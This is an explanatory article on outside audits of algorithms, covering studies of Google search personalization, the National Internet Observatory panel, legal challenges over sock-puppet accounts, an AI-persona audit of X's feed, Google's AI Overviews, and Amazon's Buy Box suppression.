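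The researchers compared the pages using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top results. Personalization was generally low. It was 19.3 percent higher for people logged in to Google than for those who were not, and it did not differ overall by political party. People with only mild opinions of Trump, for or against, saw the most personalization. That finding is uncertain because the tests counted every pair of pages as a separate observation, although the pages came from only 187 people.

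Robertson and colleagues did not use a second incognito window, so they had no measure of noise to subtract. Their comparison of logged-in and logged-out users is still fairly safe, since noise should affect both groups about equally. The change over time is less reliable. The pages differed most on January 20, by 37.6 percent more than on February 17. (The researchers call January 20 the day after the inauguration, but it was the day itself.) News results were changing quickly then, and the two windows may have differed for that reason alone. Both windows also used the same internet address, so comparing them misses most personalization by location.

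In a larger German study, *What did you see?* (2019), Krafft, Gamer and Zweig collected search results from more than 4,000 people during the 2017 election campaign. They similarly found very little room for personalization in searches related to the campaign.

Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, report more tailoring of search results than earlier studies had found. In spring 2024, they sent simulated users placed in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, and gave some of these users a history of 20 visits to local news pages. Results varied with both location and browsing history, and they varied more for searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict than for general ones such as "how to tie a tie".

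The effect of location is easy to believe, since the places were in different countries. The effect of history is more doubtful, because it also appeared on DuckDuckGo, which says it does not use browsing history. Browsers do not send DuckDuckGo the cookies of other sites, so it is unclear how the search engine could have obtained the simulated users' browsing histories. Either it had another way to recognize the users, or part of the difference was noise.

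Google's account has also changed since it told CNBC that it used only location and the immediate context of a search. Google now tells signed-in users that their search history can affect some of their results if they leave personalization on. A label at the bottom of the page shows whether the results are personalized, with a "Try without" link next to it. Anyone can use the link for a quick comparison, though Google controls both versions. The 11.7 percent figure from 2012–13 should not be treated as current, and none of the later studies replaces it because they measured different things.

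### What Google showed and what people read

All these studies used searches that researchers had chosen, but what people see in everyday life also depends on what they type. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) recorded the Google pages that people saw during their own searches. The study covers 105,327 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. Nature published it in 2023, and Northeastern University gives smaller samples for that version, 275 and 418 people.

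The researchers compared the links Google showed, the links people followed from Google, and all the pages people visited by any route. They scored each news site from -1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The partisan gap in the table is the average score for strong Republicans minus the average for strong Democrats.

| | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 | Unreliable news, 2018 | Unreliable news, 2020 |
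|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown by Google | 0.062 | 0.037 | 2.05% | 0.72% |
| Followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 | 2.36% | 2.03% |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 | 3.03% | 1.86% |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed is about as small as the difference between the scores of The Washington Post and The New York Times. The gap in what people visited is more like the difference between Fox News and Breitbart, which is further right. The first row's percentages for unreliable news count every page with at least one unreliable site, so the share of individual links that led to unreliable sites was probably even lower.

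Differences in age, other characteristics and search terms largely explained the small gap in what Google showed users. This is good evidence against a strong filter bubble on Google in those years. But the researchers did not repeat the searches in a clean browser, so statistical adjustment was their only way to separate personalization from people's choice of search terms.

Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, drive what they read. This is convincing for the links that people followed from Google, but less so for everything they visited, because other companies' algorithms led them to some of those pages. Using newer data, Quintana Mathé finds in *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet* that unreliable sites make up three times as large a share of the news people reach from Facebook as from Google.

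### The National Internet Observatory

Those newer data come from the National Internet Observatory, a permanent panel that Lazer, Wilson and their Northeastern colleague David Choffnes run with NSF funding. Earlier teams had to build an extension and recruit people for each study. The Observatory collects data continuously through a browser extension and phone apps, and other academics can apply to use the data. Its staff repeated the Nature study with data from May 2023 to April 2024 and about three times as many people. According to Quintana Mathé, the findings held up and the work took weeks instead of years.

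The panel is smaller than its founders planned. Stening, in *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project*, reported a grant of $15.7 million and a plan to follow tens of thousands of volunteers. According to the National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers* page, about 10,000 people have participated since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active. About 21 percent drop out each month, and at that rate half of any group is gone in three months.

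The panel does not represent the country well. Only 7 percent of active participants are 65 or older, compared with 22 percent of the population, and 17 percent have no education beyond high school, compared with 38 percent. Liberals are overrepresented, and many participants are professional survey takers. This matters for research on unreliable news because Robertson and colleagues found that a small number of older, strongly Republican people read most of it. Researchers can give older participants more weight, but older people who agree to let a university record their browsing may still differ from those who refuse.

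Before joining the National Internet Observatory, people must correctly answer at least five of seven questions about what they are agreeing to. The Observatory warns them in its *FAQ* that they will not be anonymous. Their data are labeled with a number instead of a name, but participants who search for their own names identify themselves, and the staff can't remove every such clue. The Observatory keeps participants' data indefinitely, even after they withdraw. An earlier Northeastern extension, whose consent form appears in *Market or Markets?* (2024), uninstalled itself at the end of 2020, and its users could ask the researchers to delete their data.

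The Observatory's main protection is controlling what leaves its computers. Outside researchers take ethics training, and their universities sign an agreement on how they may use the data. The researchers then work on Northeastern's machines and may take away only aggregate results, each covering at least 30 people. Staff check every table and graph first and forbid screenshots.

The National Internet Observatory's *Beyond APIs* (2026), a tutorial held in May, lists the data already open to applicants, including Google and Bing searches, the time people spend on web pages, and their conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. The search data also contain the AI-written summaries that people saw. Participants can keep a search or conversation private by opening an incognito window, where the extension records nothing, so the searches people most want to hide are probably missing from the data.

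## Judging an audit, and how other researchers took up the methods

Four questions will catch most of the mistakes in an outside audit:

- Did the auditors include a duplicate control to measure the noise?
- Did they send the requests at the same moment?
- Do the simulated users resemble real ones? This matters most when an audit finds nothing.
- Does the conclusion go beyond the date and the queries tested?

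An audit that fails one of these checks may still support a narrower claim than the one its authors make.

### DuckDuckGo's case against Google

In 2018 DuckDuckGo accused Google, its much larger rival, of trapping people in filter bubbles. Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’* describes the evidence. On June 24, 87 American adults searched Google at the same time for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations", first in a private window and then in an ordinary one. Most saw results that no other participant saw. Logging out and using a private window made almost no difference, which DuckDuckGo took to mean that Google's users could not escape the bubble.

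Danny Sullivan, who speaks for Google on search, replied that heavy personalization was a myth. He said results can differ, but usually because of location, language, device or time.

The participants were real people who searched at the same time, so the study passes two of the checks. But Search Engine Land mentions no duplicate control. At Northeastern, even identical browsers often got the same links in a different order, so many of the 87 people could have seen unique pages because of noise alone.

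The finding about private windows fits Google's reply better than DuckDuckGo's accusation. Hiding people's cookies and logins changed almost nothing, so these probably didn't cause much of the variation. Noise and location, which a private window does not hide, are likelier causes. The two companies also disagreed about what "personalization" means, since Google does not count location as personalization and Hannak and colleagues do. Three searches on contested political subjects on one day cannot support a claim about Google Search as a whole.

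### Fake accounts in court

Websites often forbid fake accounts in their terms of service, and researchers feared that breaking those terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A first offense can bring up to five years in prison in some cases, such as when the information obtained is worth more than $5,000.

In 2016 four professors and a media organization challenged the law in *Sandvig v. Barr*. An early opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) names the professors as Christian Sandvig, Karrie Karahalios, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson. The professors wanted to test whether job websites discriminate by race and gender, which meant giving the sites false information. They argued that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

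The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented them. According to the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr* page, the court decided in 2018 that the law did not cover most of their plans but did cover fictitious accounts on job sites. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) went further than its 2018 decision, ruling that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Because this made the researchers' plans legal under that law, the judge dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, still counts this as a win for the researchers.

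The ruling was a limited win. The ACLU's own lawyers call it "just one judge's opinion", and other courts need not follow it. The litigation consultancy DisputeSoft points out that website owners can still sue people who break their terms. Wilson and his fellow plaintiffs later joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* in *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about the same law. In 2021 the Court ruled for Van Buren and read the law narrowly, but he was a police officer who had misused a database, so the decision did not directly concern researchers who use fake accounts.

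### An audit with the company's permission

In summer 2020 Wilson led an audit of pymetrics, a startup that screened job candidates for employers. The audit needed no fake accounts because the company gave his team its source code, documentation and representative data. Pymetrics said it retrained its models until they met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which every group should pass a hiring test at at least four-fifths the rate of the most successful group. Wilson writes in *Algorithm Audits* that the team examined whether the code applied the rule, whether malicious inputs or human error could defeat it, and whether pymetrics used demographic data to train its models.

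Nobody could have answered these questions by sending in fake applications, but the access came with conditions. Pymetrics paid Northeastern through a research contract, Wilson promised not to take a job with a competitor, and the published report omits a section on how the company trains its models. To protect its independence, the team kept the right to publish and did not tell pymetrics which tests it would run. The auditors wrote the report alone, but Wilson's curriculum vitae lists pymetrics's cofounder, Frida Polli, as a coauthor of a 2021 paper about the audit.

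The question was also narrower than in most outside audits. The team mainly checked whether the software did what pymetrics said it did, using data the company supplied.

### How far the methods spread

For *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), Bandy screened more than 500 papers and found 62 audits of algorithms in public use. The 2013 Google study is the earliest audit of personalization among them. By a count of Bandy's tables, Wilson coauthored 12 of the 62, including four of the six sock-puppet audits published by 2016. These numbers measure output more than influence. Bandy found papers partly by searching for those that cite the 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, and this method may favor researchers who knew each other's work.

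Other researchers audited algorithms before Wilson or independently of him. The oldest audit in Bandy's review is a 2012 study by Mikians and colleagues, who used sock puppets to look for price discrimination. Feuz and colleagues studied personalization on Google in 2011, but Bandy's review does not include their paper. In 2013, the same year as Wilson's Google study, Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names and found that ads suggesting an arrest appeared more often with names associated with Black people. Safiya Noble reported that year that five of Google's top ten results for "black girls" were sexualized or pornographic. Audits of image software mostly follow Joy Buolamwini, who tested face-analysis programs in 2018. One program made errors on 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men and 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women.

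Better evidence of influence comes from groups that reused the Northeastern design. Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021), in *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, cite the Google study as one of only four earlier projects of this kind that shared their code. They ran hundreds of simulated users on eight search engines, including Russia's Yandex and China's Baidu. As at Northeastern, the users searched at the same moment, and several machines ran under identical conditions to capture noise in the results. But each simulated user cleared its browser after every search and started another after seven minutes, whereas Northeastern waited 11 minutes.

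Ulloa and colleagues had to write their own software because Northeastern's code depended on PhantomJS, which was no longer being developed. The design has outlasted the code, and researchers may also remember it more accurately than the findings. Ulloa and colleagues write that browsing history affected Google's results in the 2013 study, but Hannak and colleagues had found no such effect.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) takes its definition of an audit from the 2021 methods monograph that Wilson wrote with Metaxa, Sandvig and others. The study's sock puppets each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as far-right politics, and then tried one of six ways to get rid of similar recommendations. A control group only refreshed the page, which showed how much the recommendations would have changed anyway. Clicking "Not interested" worked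 best, removing 88 percent of the unwanted videos from the homepage on average. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44 percent had not known the button existed.

Robertson and Wilson released WebSearcher, a set of tools for auditing web search, in 2020. The release alone does not show that other researchers used it. Their work on autocomplete, the feature that suggests searches as a person types, has a clearer successor. In 2019 Robertson, Wilson and two colleagues took the suggestions that Google and Bing gave for a search, entered each one as a new search, and repeated this to build a tree of suggestions.

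Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, applied the method to the names of 55 German politicians. They also added each letter of the alphabet to every name, which raised the maximum number of first-level suggestions per name from 10 to 270. Over two days in February 2022 they collected 21,407 suggestions. They dropped Gerd Müller, a former minister, because most of his suggestions were about a more famous soccer player.

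Haak and Schaer sorted the rest into politics, places and personal matters. Male and female politicians differed in the politics and places groups but not in the personal one. Gender explained less than 10 percent of the variation, and with so many comparisons, one or two differences could easily be due to chance.

### AI agents as sock puppets

Scripted users behave more predictably than people do. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the script with a language model. They used census and survey data to write 14 personas, each with an age, gender, hometown, education and political outlook. In the role of each persona, OpenAI's GPT-4o then read posts on X, formerly Twitter, and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

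The researchers ran 80 accounts for each persona. Twenty showed X the persona's own traits. In each of the other three groups of 20, the researchers changed one trait that X could see or infer: age, gender or location. They kept the instructions to GPT-4o the same, so all 80 accounts behaved according to the same persona even when the traits presented to X differed. With 20 copies in every group, the researchers could measure noise far better than with Northeastern's single duplicate.

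The 1,120 accounts were active from November 5, 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28. They spent half their sessions on the "For You" feed, whose posts X's algorithm selects, and half on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% |
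| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% |

The changes are relative, so toxic posts rose from 3.9 percent of the feed to about 5.4 percent. The increase came from the left-leaning personas, whose For You feeds had 80 percent more toxic posts, while there was no significant change for the right-leaning ones.

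Changing the visible traits had little effect on average. Two of 18 average effects looked significant, but neither was still significant after correcting for the number of tests. Among individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to the same trait differently for different kinds of users. Their overall tests support this, but they call the analysis exploratory, and it isn't yet known which of the 26 effects are real.

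It is also unclear how lifelike the agents were. GPT-4o had instructions to do something active at least once every five posts, and all the accounts were new. This matters more for the comparison of feeds, because X may choose posts based on what an account likes and follows, than for the comparison of traits, where every account of a persona had the same instructions.

The researchers consulted a law clinic before they began. They cite *Sandvig v. Barr* as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate terms of service, but the ruling that helped researchers most came in 2020. In that ruling, the court held only that such violations are not a crime under one law.

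### When the answer changes every time

Google now puts an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above many of its search results. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), including Wilson, tested these summaries on 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy, based on real Bing searches. They searched Google from one New York address on April 8 and 9, 2025, without logging in.

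An Overview appeared on 84 percent of the pages, and a featured snippet, which is a passage copied from a website, appeared on 32.5 percent. Human coders judged the two inconsistent on 32.3 percent of the 322 pages that had both. Only 1.8 percent of the 322, or about six pages, had direct contradictions. On one of these, the Overview listed feta as potentially unsafe during pregnancy and the snippet listed it as safe. The numbers did not match on 18.7 percent, and the answers differed in some other way on 11.8 percent. For "how to bring up a newborn baby", the Overview was about raising a child and the snippet was about lifting one.

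The coders also found that only 11 percent of Overviews and 7 percent of snippets suggested consulting a medical professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, which makes the noise floor harder to handle. Hu and colleagues note that Google commonly rephrases its Overviews "even for identical searches". If an auditor compared Overviews word for word, nearly every pair of duplicates would differ, so the noise floor would be close to 100 percent and a real effect would be almost impossible to detect.

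Comparing the meaning of the answers helps, but the meaning can vary too. Suppose Google's Overview calls a food unsafe 70 percent of the time and safe 30 percent of the time. Two identical searches will contradict each other 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An auditor who searches once from each of two accounts could easily mistake the difference for personalization. The solution is to repeat each search many times from both accounts and compare the proportions of safe and unsafe answers.

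Hu and colleagues did not measure this noise floor. In September 2024 they compared searches from five US cities and found no significant difference in how often Overviews appeared or in the content of a sample of them. But they do not report repeating searches from the same city, and they collected most of the study's data seven months later, using a different set of questions.

The missing noise floor hardly affects the overall percentages, because random variation mostly averages out over hundreds of pages. It does affect single examples such as the feta page, which another search might not reproduce. It also weakens one of the study's more reassuring results, that there was no significant sign of Overviews echoing the slant of a question. The researchers tested this with three versions each of 118 questions, asking for example whether juice is "safe" or "unsafe" for infants. The result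 was close to significant (p = 0.08), and with only one answer to each version, noise could have hidden a modest effect.

### Amazon's missing Buy Box

The Buy Box is the part of an Amazon page with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons, and 98 percent of the site's sales go through it. Amazon sometimes removes it, so shoppers have to open another page to buy the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is suing Amazon, argues that this discourages sellers from charging less on other websites. Amazon says it is protecting customers from bad offers.

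*Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon* (Gleason, Zhang and Wilson, 2026) examines what triggers the Buy Box's removal. The researchers checked 17,754 products every hour from March 13 to May 7, 2024, and collected prices from 59,301 competing websites. The data collection cost $8 a day. They chose products whose price or featured seller changed often. The Buy Box was missing in 6.4 percent of their observations, compared with 1.5 percent in a broader sample.

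In any given hour, a product normally had about a 0.08 percent chance of losing its Buy Box. If the featured seller dropped out and left no equally good offer, the chance rose by 4.8 percentage points. It rose by 4.3 points if the seller raised the price by 10 percent or more, but by only 0.22 points if Walmart had a lower price.

Gleason and colleagues conclude that the main triggers fit Amazon's explanation, with some support for the FTC's. But the Walmart effect may be more important than it looks, because Walmart's price can stay lower for days, while a seller drops out only once. If the extra risk stayed at 0.22 points an hour, it would add up to about five points in a day.

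The researchers then compared products that had lost the Buy Box with similar products that still had it. The affected products fell sharply in Amazon's search results within an hour, and their sales ranks were 12 percent worse after two days. Prices on competing sites did not change measurably in that time. Amazon decided when to remove the box, so a factor the researchers could not see, such as low stock, may explain part of the difference. About 23 percent of the removals lasted only an hour. The researchers describe no duplicate requests from a second machine, which could have shown whether the removals affected all shoppers.

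The study's timing further limits its conclusion. The FTC had sued six months before the study began, and Amazon had dropped its explicit rule against lower prices elsewhere about five years earlier, so its past behavior may have been different. Internal records can provide more evidence of motives. Shopifreaks' *Unsealed court documents show Amazon suppressed sellers’ Buy Box access* (2026), an article in a trade newsletter, describes emails and testimony from California's lawsuit against Amazon. According to one deposition, a seller lost access to the Buy Box because his product cost one cent less at Walmart. Amazon denies using the Buy Box to push up prices on other sites. Hourly checks could have recorded the removal and the one-cent difference, but not Amazon's reason.
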